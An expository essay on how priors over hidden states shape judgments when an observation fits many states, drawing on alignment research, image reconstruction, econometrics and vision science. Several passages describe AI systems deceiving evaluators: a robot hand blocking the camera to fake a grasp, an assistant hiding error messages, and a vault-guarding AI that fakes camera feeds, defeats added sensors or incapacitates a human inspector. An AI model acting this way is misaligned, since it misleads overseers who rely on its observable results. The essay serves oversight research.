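# Choosing a prior over hidden states that produce the same observation, and its effect on the inferred value of a situation

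## How one picture can fit many situations

A person who judges a situation through a camera, a log file or someone else's report sees only part of it. Many different states of the world can produce the same image, so the person's judgment depends on how likely they think each state is. Statisticians call the probabilities someone holds before looking a *prior*. Choosing a prior is an old problem in statistics, and it arises wherever the data fit more than one cause. Examples include sharpening a blurred photograph and ordinary eyesight, where a flat image on the retina fits many arrangements of solid objects. More recently, the problem has arisen in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People train and check these systems largely by what they appear to have done, and a system can appear to have done a job that it has not done.

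### A vault, a robot hand and a log file

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. These combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage people would judge to be good.

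Nothing in that loop checks the diamond. A person can follow some of the action sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated. A complicated sequence might stop the burglar, swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or leave the camera transmitting a false picture. In all three cases, the video shows a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues model the evaluator as someone with a Bayes net, a web of probabilistic connections between facts. The evaluator sees the video and the list of actions, and infers from them how likely the unseen facts are, including whether the diamond is still in the room.

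The vault is a thought experiment, but a real case had occurred four years earlier with a simulated robot. OpenAI and DeepMind were testing an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. A person picked which of two short video clips was closer to the goal, a program inferred a reward function from those choices, and the robot learned to score well on it. The method worked for a backflip but was less successful for grasping. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) attributes the mistake to the evaluators' beliefs. They saw a hand in front of a ball, sometimes believed it was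 grasping the ball, and gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth. They could then tell a hand hovering in front of the ball from a hand closed around it without revising their opinion of grasping or their expectations about robots, because the two situations now looked different. But somebody first had to notice the trick and work out which two situations looked the same in the video, and OpenAI presents the lines as a fix for that problem only.

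Extra cameras in the vault would serve the same purpose as the white lines. Christiano and colleagues think it good to have many independent sensors, and they consider cameras that watch one another and evaluators who pay extremely close attention. They do not rely on these measures, because they want a method that works in the worst case and a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat any sensors the owner installs. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They count a person sent down to look as one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates that person and writes the person's report.

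Text can be as ambiguous as video. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands, and that can send error messages where the user never sees them. A log without errors is then equally consistent with an assistant that left the system untouched and one that tried the installation, failed, and hid the failure.

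### States, observations and preimages

A *state*, written s, is a full description of how things are, including what no sensor shows. An *observation*, written o, is what the evaluator receives. The *observation function* O is the rule that says which observation each state produces, so o = O(s). The *preimage* of an observation is the set of all states that would produce it:

O⁻¹(o) = { s : O(s) = o }

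The preimage is the set of all states that could have produced the picture, and it may contain thousands. Its notation looks like that of an ordinary inverse, which would return only one state. If the preimage contains a single state, the observation identifies it and the evaluator needs no prior.

What counts as "the same observation" depends on the viewer as well as the camera. Two frames of the robot video may differ in a few pixels and still look identical to a person, in which case they are one observation for that person's judgment. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls two inputs equivalent for an evaluator when they lead to the same percept. These equivalences divide the set of all inputs into separate cells. Anything the evaluator computes from percepts must come out the same throughout a cell, because equal percepts fed into the same calculation give equal results.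 An evaluator who has only the picture of a diamond to go on must therefore give the same verdict whether the diamond is there or gone. More careful thought can change that verdict, but it can't make the verdict differ between the two situations.

Scott Viteri, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, put the evaluator's predicament into a formula during the online discussion of ARC's report. It has two ingredients. A function called Camera takes each world state to a camera image. A function called H, the human judgment, takes each world state to a yes or a no. Viteri's example was a picture of happy people. A world of happy people would produce that picture, and so would a world in which someone had manipulated the camera, or one in which nanobots had staged the scene. (Viteri describes Camera as surjective, which strictly means only that every image has at least one state behind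 it. The trouble comes from Camera being many-to-one.)

H applies to worlds, because worlds are what people care about, and there is no separate H for images. An image is all the person gets, though. So the person makes do with a substitute, H′, which runs the camera backwards and then judges the result:

H′(image) = H(Camera⁻¹(image))

Taken literally, the formula does not work. Camera⁻¹(image) is a whole set of states, some of them good and some terrible, while H accepts one state at a time. Something has to pick. Viteri's guess was that in practice a person picks whichever state is most likely in advance, according to a human distribution over world states. (Viteri then proposed narrowing the set by using a model that predicts the camera accurately.)

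The formula is helpful mainly because it makes explicit a step that people take without noticing. Someone who glances at the screen and says "that looks fine" is judging the world behind the picture, and that judgment relies on a probability distribution over the worlds that could have produced it.

To make this calculable, we replace the yes-or-no judgment H with a number V(s), the value of state s, so that a disaster can count for more than a disappointment. We also replace the single most likely state with the whole preimage, which is the set of all states that produce the same observation, and weight each state by its probability.

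### Bayes' rule with a deterministic camera

The weights come from Bayes' rule. Let P(s) be the prior probability of state s, and P(o | s) the probability that state s produces observation o. The *posterior*, the probability of the state once the observation is in, is

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / Σ P(o | s′) P(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. A camera is deterministic if each state always produces the same image. P(o | s) is then 1 for every state in the preimage and 0 for every other state, and the rule shrinks to

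P(s | o) = P(s) / P(O⁻¹(o)) if s is in the preimage, and 0 otherwise,

where P(O⁻¹(o)) is the total prior probability of the preimage. In words: cross out the states that do not fit the image, then scale up the rest until they sum to one. The result is the *conditional prior*, the prior restricted to one preimage and rescaled, and for a deterministic camera it is the same thing as the posterior. Real cameras are noisy, and with a noisy one P(o | s) takes values between 0 and 1, so that some states fade instead of vanishing.

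The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these two steps zeroing and rescaling, and gives an intuitive reason for rescaling by a common factor. If the evidence would be true in both of two possibilities, it seems to favour them equally, so a person who began twice as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident. In the vault, a picture of a diamond would appear whether the diamond was safe or the camera compromised, so seeing it leaves the ratio between the probabilities of those two possibilities the same as in the prior.

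Researchers who study planning with incomplete information use the term *belief state* for a probability distribution over hidden states, given the observations so far (*Belief Memory*, 2026).

The *inferred value* of an observation is then the average of the states' values under the posterior:

V̂(o) = Σ P(s | o) V(s)

The average is the usual starting point, though other rules are possible. Lang and colleagues use it to model the people who compare an AI system's behaviours in RLHF. Their evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what was visible, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief, where the return is the total value of everything in one run. The belief can be any probability distribution. Their results do not require it to come from Bayes' rule, which is useful because real evaluators may reason badly.

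Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that humans form probability distributions over entire sequences of states. They think people judge by a smaller number of high-level features. This seems right about people, and practical calculations also leave out details such as the dust on a vault's floor. One can group all the states that produce the same image and have the same value, add up their probabilities, and treat the group as a single state without changing the inferred value.

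### One image under two priors

Three such lumps are enough for the vault. Either the diamond is present, or it is gone and the camera works, or it is gone and someone has tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The situation is worth 1 if the diamond is present and −9 if it is gone and the camera has been tampered with. We can think of the large penalty as the harm from a theft that nobody knows to investigate. Suppose the camera shows a diamond, and two owners look at the image with different priors.

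| State | Camera shows | Value | First owner: prior | First owner: posterior | Second owner: prior | Second owner: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | Diamond | 1 | 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.80 | 0.842 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | Empty pedestal | not needed | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | Diamond | −9 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.158 |
| **Inferred value of the image** | | | | **0.78** | | **−0.58** |

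For the first owner, the image rules out the theft in front of a working camera, which had a prior of 0.08. The states left in the preimage have a total prior of 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 0.90/0.92 = 0.978 that the diamond is there and 0.02/0.92 = 0.022 that there was tampering. The inferred value is therefore 0.978 × 1 + 0.022 × (−9) = 0.78.

The reassuring picture raised the probability of tampering, the worst case, from 0.020 to 0.022. This happened because the picture ruled out visible theft, whose probability was then divided between the two remaining states in proportion to their prior probabilities. The diamond's presence gained far more probability than tampering did, but the odds between them stayed at 45 to 1.

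The value 0.78 also matches neither of the situations the owner might be in. It is 0.22 too low if the diamond is there and 9.78 too high if it is gone. These errors cancel when weighted by the owner's own probabilities, so the average is only as reliable as those probabilities.

If the owner never thought of a state, its prior is in effect zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero however many reassuring images arrive. For example, an owner might not have considered that a convincing fake could be on the pedestal. That state belongs in the bottom row of the table, since it also makes the picture look good while the diamond is missing.

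The second owner trusts the camera less, perhaps after hearing of a break-in at a similar vault, and holds priors of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The preimage now has a total prior probability of 0.95, so the probability of tampering given the image is 0.15/0.95 = 0.158, and the inferred value is 0.842 − 1.421 = −0.58. This owner still thinks it about 84% likely that the diamond is on its pedestal, but a roughly one-in-six chance of losing 9 outweighs a five-in-six chance of gaining 1. If both owners had considered only the single most likely state, as in Viteri's description, each would have pictured the diamond safely in place and valued the image at 1, and their disagreement would not have shown.

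## What the observation settles and what the prior supplies

The picture ruled out a visibly empty pedestal for both vault owners, but it gave them no basis for dividing the remaining probability between a safe diamond and a tampered camera. Anyone checking such a judgment should first separate what the observation determines from what the prior supplies, because more data of the same kind can correct only the parts of the judgment that the observation bears on.

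### Two pixels and their average

The separation is easiest to see when the measurement is linear, meaning that the sensor adds up parts of the state with fixed weights. Suppose a state consists of two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a sensor shows only that their average is 0.5. The pixels could be (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), or any other pair of the form (0.5 − t, 0.5 + t) with t between −0.5 and 0.5.

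The reading fixes the sum of the pixels but not t. Changing t adds to one pixel exactly what it subtracts from the other, so the reading stays the same. The *null space* of a linear measurement is the set of all changes to the state that do not change the reading. If a matrix K turns the state x into the data y = Kx, the null space contains every z for which Kz = 0. Here K is the row (½, ½), and its null space consists of the multiples of (−1, 1). The preimage of a reading is the set of all physically possible states that result from adding a vector in the null space to any one state that fits the reading.

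Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2026), in *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures*, write the same thing as

x = K†y + z, with z in the null space of K

where K†y is the smallest state that fits the data. For the two pixels it is (0.5, 0.5). They work on medical scans, and they build on a method that keeps the two terms apart in its arithmetic. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic images, proposes a complete image. The method throws away the part of the proposal that the scanner did measure, puts the real data in its place, and keeps the rest. If the network proposes (0.2, 0.9), the method keeps the deviations from the average, (−0.35, 0.35), and adds them to (0.5, 0.5). The result is (0.15, 0.85), which fits the sensor perfectly. Had the network proposed (0.9, 0.2), the result would have been (0.85,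 0.15), with an equally perfect fit. The data have no bearing on which of these is right. Morotti and colleagues improve the method by blending successive proposals, and they prove that the blending alters only the null-space part.

Everything in the null space comes from the prior, though the reading can still affect what a person believes about it. Someone might believe that pixels averaging 0.5 usually lie on an edge, while pixels averaging 0.9 usually belong to a plain white wall. For that person, a reading of 0.5 makes a strong contrast more likely. But the link between average and contrast was already in the prior, and no reading from this sensor could confirm it. Limits on the possible pixel values work the same way. If the average is 0, both pixels must be 0 because nothing is darker than black, so the preimage shrinks to a single state.

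Answering with an average, to avoid choosing between hidden states, can produce a state that the evaluator has ruled out. For example, an evaluator who thinks (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely, and rules out everything else, will minimise the expected squared error by answering (0.5, 0.5), which is a grey patch.

### PULSE and the portrait of Barack Obama

Programs that sharpen photographs ran into this problem on a much larger scale. Their developers usually trained them to minimize the pixel-by-pixel error, and the output that does this best is a weighted average of all the realistic images that would shrink to the given one. Averaging many sharp faces produces a blurry face. *PULSE*, a 2020 paper by Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University, attributed the blur to this averaging and proposed no longer trying to recover the original. Their program, also called PULSE, looks for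 any one realistic image that shrinks to the input.

PULSE relies on StyleGAN, a face generator that NVIDIA researchers trained on photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. PULSE starts with a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures the mismatch. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch and repeats this for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds. The search stays on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere because nearly all the lists StyleGAN normally receives lie close to that surface, and lists from elsewhere may not give realistic faces.

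The input can be as small as 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 numbers in each colour channel. The output has 1,048,576 per channel, so the null space has 1,048,320 dimensions. Searches from different random starting points could produce images of visibly different people that all shrink to the same input.

According to Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More 60 Times Sharper* (2020), 40 people rated 1,440 images on a scale from one to five. PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real high-quality photographs and 2.92 for the next best program. An automatic measure of naturalness ranked PULSE's faces above the real photographs. On a standard measure of pixel-by-pixel closeness to the original, however, PULSE scored below plain bicubic enlargement, which smooths between the known pixels without generating a face. PULSE's developers had not aimed at that measure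 and gave it no weight. The raters judged image quality and were not asked whether each face was the right one. Duke's announcement warned that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person".

In June 2020 a Twitter user put a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama through Face Depixelizer, an online tool that the programmer Denis Malimonov had built on PULSE, and got back the face of a white man. VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that the engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness then ran PULSE on a personal computer, and it turned pixelated pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu into white women.

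The pixelated portrait was consistent with Obama's face. Menon and colleagues had pointed out that the original photograph is always among the realistic images that shrink to the pixelated one. Other faces were also in that set, and the search returned one of them.

The revised version of *PULSE* (2020) examines why this happened. Searching on spheres of a different radius seemed to have no effect, and neither did trying many more random starts. The developers also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 faces per group from FairFace, a more balanced collection. The search found a matching face for 79.2% of the Black faces, 83.4% of the white ones and 90.2% of the Latino ones, differences they judged too small to be the main cause. That left StyleGAN itself, which generates white faces much more often than others. This suggested to them that "more of the prior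 density may be dedicated to white faces". They cite an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. If equal shares of both groups matched a given blurred image, there would be about seven times as many white matches as Black ones. The real ratio varies from picture to picture, since a blurred portrait carries some information about skin tone, mixed up with the lighting.

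(The news item *Image Resolution in Black and White* presents the range from 79 to 90% as PULSE's accuracy about race after retraining on more diverse data. That is a misreading. The developers used FairFace only for testing, and the percentages count how often the search found any face that matched, of whatever race.)

The paper as first published had no such section. It raised the worry that a generator of this type might cover only some faces, but reported no sign of this in practice. The test photographs came from CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the revised paper notes that almost 90% of the faces in it are white. Because these photographs resemble the faces the prior covers, testing on them couldn't show which faces it leaves out.

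People on Twitter recognised Obama in the same pixels that PULSE turned into a stranger's face. They had no extra data, but in their prior one very famous face outweighed the many unknown faces that would also fit. The revised paper's claim that PULSE demonstrates the impossibility of recognising faces from blurry images seems too strong. The pixels alone may not identify anybody, but combined with a short list of candidates they sometimes do. Such a list can also mislead, and the same viewers would likely have misidentified a stranger who happened to look like Obama when blurred.

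### Invented detail in reconstructed scans

PULSE's developers said that it makes imaginary people and should not be used for identification. A medical scan, however, has to show the actual patient. A program that reconstructs a scan from too few measurements also has to fill a null space, and researchers call the resulting false details *hallucinations*. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of AI-accelerated MRI in which 94.5% of the sequences had good or fair image quality, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of them, and some could have been mistaken for signs of disease.

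They prove a limit on how well any program can do. Suppose that two realistic images, x and x′, both fit the measurement, and the program answers z. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to x′. So z lies at least half that distance from one of them, and that one may be the true image. The worst possible error is therefore at least half the diameter of the preimage, which they call the feasible set. In the two-pixel example, (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie 1.41 apart, so every answer risks an error of at least 0.71. The grey answer achieves this minimum, so no program can have a smaller worst-case error, whatever its training or prior.

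A further theorem applies to programs that fit the data and return one image or a tight cluster of images. For any size below half the diameter, there is some true image to which such a program will add a false detail of that size. The theorem does not apply to a program that returns widely different images (much as some statisticians report results for a whole set of priors), but a radiologist may find such output of little use. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that otherwise, the way to avoid false details is to change the measurement problem, for instance by reducing the noise or measuring more.

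In their experiment with handwritten digits, noise caused the errors. They shrank the digits and trained a network to restore them. Shrinking has a null space, but no two digits in the collection had the same small version, so without noise each small image had only one possible source in the collection. The network trained without noise produced no false digits in the first 100 test images. It even restored 1s, 3s and 4s, which the researchers had left out of its training. They then trained networks with noise about as large as the gap between the most similar small images. These networks produced false digits, and more of them at the higher noise level. The two-pixel example therefore needs a qualification. A sensor can't register changes in the null space, but such a change makes a reading ambiguous only if it leads from one plausible state to another.

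Iagaru and colleagues propose a test of whether a detail in a scan came from the measurement. They take a cyst from another patient's scan, remove everything the scanner would register, and paste the rest into the scan in question. If the result still looks like a real brain, the scanner cannot distinguish this patient with the cyst from this patient without it. They tried the test on brain scans accelerated eightfold, using a standard reconstruction network. A pasted cyst of the pineal gland, deep in the brain, still looked realistic, but the network's reconstruction did not contain it, so a patient with such a cyst would have received a clean scan. The removal step badly distorted a larger mass because the scanner registers much of it, so a program whose output fits the data could not have invented that mass in its original form. The test also applies to absences, so the clean area in the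 cyst patient's scan is as much a product of the prior as an invented cyst would be.

Another of their tests, which needs no pasting, searches a collection for the two most different images that fit the same measurement. It found no usable pair among more than 16,500 brain slices. The measurements were still ambiguous, as the pasted cyst had shown, and the researchers note that a finite collection can only underestimate the diameter. They made 2,000 pairs by swapping the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, between scans, and kept 1,686 after checks. The larger of the network's two errors on each pair was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, but it was of the same order of magnitude.

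Inspecting the output carefully is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) divide the work of a diffusion-based program into a step towards what the prior makes likely and a step towards the data. They trace unsupported detail to the prior step and change only that step. Their version backs up slightly, computes the prior's move from there, and applies it at the original point. Three readers then compared old and new reconstructions of 1,000 faces, once without the original photographs and once with them. For faces blurred by motion, most readers agreed on a winner in only 6 of the 1,000 pairs without the originals, and the new version won 2 of those. With the originals, they agreed on 28 pairs, and the new version won 23.

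The effect was small, since nearly all the pairs were ties. It was larger where a square was missing from the middle of the face, which left the prior more to fill in. There the new version won by 68 pairs to 6 when readers couldn't see the originals and by 102 to 10 when they could. The blurred faces are more worrying for anyone judging from observations, because readers could seldom tell which reconstruction was more faithful until they saw the original beside it.

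Jin, Li and Li (2026), in *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems*, hold the prior and the program fixed and change only the measurement. In one experiment, the program completes a handwritten digit from some of its rows. Given every fourth row, it completed a 9 as a tidy 7 that matched those rows. Their remedy takes the measurements in two stages. The program first receives seven rows and generates several digits that fit them. The method then picks four more rows to distinguish between those candidates. With eleven rows in total, the relative error was 0.150, compared with 0.203 for the better of two evenly spaced patterns and 0.217 for the best random choice.

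On MRI data the gain was smaller, from 0.0662 for the strongest standard sampling pattern to 0.0620, with both using 53 lines of data. Since nothing else had changed, the improvement came from where the scanner measured. The method chooses measurements by looking for differences among the candidates that the prior generates, so it won't choose one to test a possibility that the prior never generates, just as an owner who never thought of a fake diamond wouldn't check for one.

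### Why the odds inside a preimage never move

The scans suggest a general fact about evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a proof in one line. Let s₁ and s₂ be two states with prior probabilities above zero. Let D be any body of data that the evaluator could collect, whether a single image or ten years of footage. Suppose that both states give every such D the same probability, so that P(D | s₁) = P(D | s₂). Then, for any D that actually arrives,

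P(s₁ | D) / P(s₂ | D) = [P(D | s₁) / P(D | s₂)] × [P(s₁) / P(s₂)] = P(s₁) / P(s₂)

P(D) appears in both posteriors and cancels, and the likelihood ratio equals 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

The proof holds for D of any size and does not assume that successive images are independent. Choosing cleverly where to look next does not help either, as long as the choice is among observations of this kind, because the choice depends on what the evaluator has seen so far, which is equally probable under both states. If the tampered camera reproduces the honest picture exactly, the first vault owner's odds will still be 45 to 1 after a year of watching.

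Enough evidence outweighs any prior if the states differ, even slightly, in the observations they produce. Suppose an honest video feed flickers in 50% of hours and a tampered one in 51%. If the feed is tampered, each hour lowers the natural logarithm of the odds that it is honest by about 0.0002 on average. The owner starts with odds of 45 to 1 that the feed is honest, and the natural logarithm of 45 is 3.8, so the odds fall to even after roughly 19,000 hours, a little over two years. If the two feeds produced identical observations, the odds would stay at 45 to 1.

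Economists have lived with this problem for decades, because different accounts of how an economy works can imply the same statistics. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call two such accounts observationally equivalent. They sort the possibilities into groups whose members all give every data set the same probability, and this splits the prior in two. In the notation used here, if G is the group that contains the state s,

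P(s | D) = P(s | G) × P(G | D)

Giacomini and Kitagawa call the probability of the group, P(G), the revisable part of the prior because data can change it. They call the probability of the state within its group, P(s | G), unrevisable because data don't change it. With a deterministic camera, each group is a preimage, the set of states that produce the same image, and the unrevisable part is the conditional prior over those states.

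Pictures can revise the first owner's 0.92 on states that look like a diamond, but not how that 0.92 is split between a safe diamond and tampering, which stays at 0.978 to 0.022. A clear picture raised the 0.92 to 1. If the camera is unreliable, and glare makes an empty pedestal look like a diamond one time in ten, one picture raises it only to 0.991. Further pictures of a diamond then raise it toward 1, provided the glare comes and goes independently from one picture to the next.

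Conclusions in applied research can depend on the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Giacomini and Kitagawa re-examined a standard statistical model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Researchers often narrow down such a model by assuming only the direction of certain effects. These assumptions turned out to narrow it little, so the usual Bayesian answers came largely from the unrevisable part of the prior. When Giacomini and Kitagawa let that part vary freely, all the 90% ranges they reported included an effect of zero. Someone who read only the usual answers might easily have mistaken a result of the prior for evidence from the data.

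*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) had made the general point that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". A person can always carry out a Bayesian analysis when the data fail to separate the possibilities, provided that the prior covers everything and its probabilities sum to one, but the probabilities for some quantities will be the same afterwards as before. In the two-pixel example, if the prior treats the average and the contrast as independent, measuring the average doesn't change any belief about the contrast. In the vault example, the probability of tampering given that the picture shows a diamond stays the same, although the overall probability of tampering rose slightly.

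Poirier also warns about improper priors, whose total probability is infinite. Statisticians sometimes use them to express ignorance. They often do no harm because the data make the total finite, but here the data may not. If the contrast could be any number and the prior treats all numbers alike, measuring the average still leaves the contrast spread over the whole number line, so the evaluator has no usable probabilities for it.

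### A sensor that separates the states

An observation does help distinguish the states if it is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose the owners install a weight sensor under the pedestal that reads normal with probability 0.99 if the diamond is there and 0.05 if it is not. Assume that, given the state, the sensor's errors are independent of the camera's picture. A normal reading then multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by 0.99/0.05, or 19.8. The first owner's odds rise from 45:1 to 891:1, and the probability of tampering falls from 0.022 to about 0.001.

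| | Picture alone | Picture and normal weight | Picture and abnormal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner: probability of tampering | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.679 |
| First owner: inferred value | 0.78 | 0.99 | −5.79 |
| Second owner: probability of tampering | 0.158 | 0.009 | 0.947 |
| Second owner: inferred value | −0.58 | 0.91 | −8.47 |

With the picture alone, the owners' valuations are 1.36 apart. After a normal reading they are 0.08 apart, although neither owner has adopted the other's prior. An abnormal reading leaves a larger gap, but both owners then think a disaster is more likely than not.

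On average, a sensor reading leaves the inferred value of the situation unchanged. Before looking at the sensor, the first owner expects an abnormal reading with probability 0.03, and the values 0.99 and −5.79, weighted by the probabilities of a normal and an abnormal reading, again average 0.78. The sensor is useful because the owner can act on the reading. Suppose an investigation costs 0.5 and, if somebody has tampered with the camera, cuts the loss from 9 to 4. With only the picture, the first owner expects to recover 0.022 × 5 = 0.11, which is less than the cost, so investigating is not worthwhile. After an abnormal reading, the expected recovery is 0.679 × 5 = 3.39, so it is. The sensor's value also depends on the prior. It is worth about 0.09 to the first owner, because abnormal readings are rare. It is worth about 0.38 to the second owner, who would have investigated on the picture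 alone and can now avoid that cost in most cases.

A second reading from the same sensor may add much less than the first. If the 0.05 reflects random faults, each independent normal reading multiplies the odds by another 19.8. But it could also mean that one thief in twenty leaves behind an object of the right weight. In that case, after the first normal reading, almost all the remaining probability of tampering comes from thieves of this kind, whose substitutes produce normal readings as reliably as the diamond does. The proof applies again to this smaller set of states, so more weighings will not change the odds within it. The owners would need a different kind of sensor, perhaps one that tests how the stone bends light.

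Christiano and colleagues reply that a sufficiently capable system might defeat any sensor the owner installs. The figure of 0.05 describes burglars, and perhaps only burglars who did not know about the scale. If the AI system that runs the vault can swap the diamond for a fake of the same weight, the relevant probability may be closer to 0.99. At 0.99 the reading favours neither state, and the first owner's probability of tampering returns to 0.022. The same could happen with the optical sensor added next. Each addition still makes the deception harder, which may be enough against a burglar or a weak system. The problem is easier in medical imaging, because cysts do not form in response to the scanner's design. In the vault, once people use the weight reading in their judgments, the system's search will also favour actions that keep that reading normal.

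## Choosing whose prior to use

A better sensor can bring two owners closer together, but some states will still look alike to every sensor they have, and someone must say how likely each of those states is. Each vault owner relied on personal expectations. They could instead have counted what happened at other vaults, or given every remaining state the same weight. (They might also try to use what the AI system running the vault knows, or decline to settle on a single prior.)

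### The evaluator's own expectations

People have expectations about almost any situation, including ones nobody has met before, and these draw on more knowledge than anyone could write down. For example, a vault owner knows without looking it up that diamonds don't evaporate and that thieves prefer not to be seen. People also use these expectations without being told to. But each person's expectations come from their own experience, which may have little to do with the case at hand.

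Eyesight is the best-studied example. A flat grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a picture of a bump with light falling on it from above, or of a dent with light falling on it from below. The two states produce the same image. If bumps and dents are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(bump | image) / P(dent | image) = P(light from above) / P(light from below)

Most people see a bump. Vision researchers call the expectation behind this the light-from-above prior.

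Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues (2017), in *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*, measured the direction from which people assume light comes in 36 children, half of them autistic, and 15 adults. The children helped a cartoon bee decide which cells of a honeycomb needed honey. Each picture showed seven shaded hexagons, turned to one of 24 angles, and a child who said that the middle one needed filling was seeing it as hollow. The researchers used each person's 120 answers to calculate the light direction that best explained what that person saw. The average direction was 12.5° left of vertical for the typical children, 12.7° for the autistic children and 12.1° for the adults. Researchers do not understand well why it leans to the left.

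Individuals varied a lot around these averages. The adults' standard deviation was about 17°, and one child's estimate was 32° to the left. Suppose the bright side of a disc faces 65° to the right of vertical. Someone who expects light from 12° to the left would see a bump, because the two directions are 77° apart. The child would see a dent, because they are 97° apart, which is more than a right angle. So even for a judgment this basic, "the human prior" is an average over people who would sometimes disagree about the same picture.

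Experience can change a person's prior. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) let people touch the objects they were looking at. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, reports that the objects felt as if they had the shapes one would see by assuming the light came from the side, and that people afterwards judged pictures as though it did. The change carried over to a different task, judging which of two sides of an object was lighter.

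*Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010) reports a later experiment on what makes people learn a new light direction. People felt on-screen objects through a mechanical arm that pushed back on the finger. The feel of the objects matched a light 30° away from the direction each person expected, so some shapes that looked like bumps felt like dents. When people viewed the objects with one eye and then touched them, the direction they expected shifted towards the new one on the first day, and some of the shift remained during the following week. A second group, who also saw the objects in depth with both eyes while touching them, learned much less despite having more information.

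Adams and colleagues think the difference comes from being wrong at first. People in the touch-only group saw a bump, then reached out and felt a dent, while people in the second group saw the correct shape from the start. To check this, the researchers gave a third group no touch, only depth information that came and went on the same schedule as touch had for the first group. This group learned about as much as the first. Deliberate judgments about vaults may not work the same way. If they do, an owner's expectations about tampering will improve slowly, because an owner who wrongly trusts a well-faked picture is never corrected.

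People also set the prior aside when they know where the light is. In *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, Proulx (2014) showed people shaded discs printed on paper. With a lamp overhead, all five observers saw every disc as if it were lit from above. With the lamp below the paper in an otherwise dark room, 14 observers did so only 48% of the time on average. A further nine observers did so 35% of the time when a board blocked the lamp's beam. Since the lamp's light no longer fell on the page, this suggests that they were using their knowledge of where the lamp was. The groups were small, and much of the effect came from some observers following the lamp while others ignored it. Colombo also describes an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which barely visible shadows overrode the prior.

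This flexibility mostly helps anyone who wants to use human expectations, since people seem to rely on the prior mainly when they have nothing better, but it also makes the prior hard to determine. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, touch training shifted the expected light direction when people judged shapes, but made no difference when they searched for an odd object among others. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* (Meng and Zaidi, 2011) studied surfaces whose shape people misread from their texture. After 40 seconds of touching, people saw the slanted surfaces correctly more than 90% of the time, but within 15 seconds of letting go they saw the wrong shape again. A questionnaire or a training session may therefore reveal a prior that the same person does not use when looking at the vault's monitor.

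### When the bad case is rare

Tampering is presumably rare, and people are poor at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 11% of targets that appeared in 44% of the images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

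Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe asked radiologists to read 100 breast scans, 50 of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also mixed the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work over many months, so that cancer was as rare as usual. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when half the scans showed cancer and 30% of the same cancers during normal work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that false alarms were somewhat less frequent when cancer was rare.

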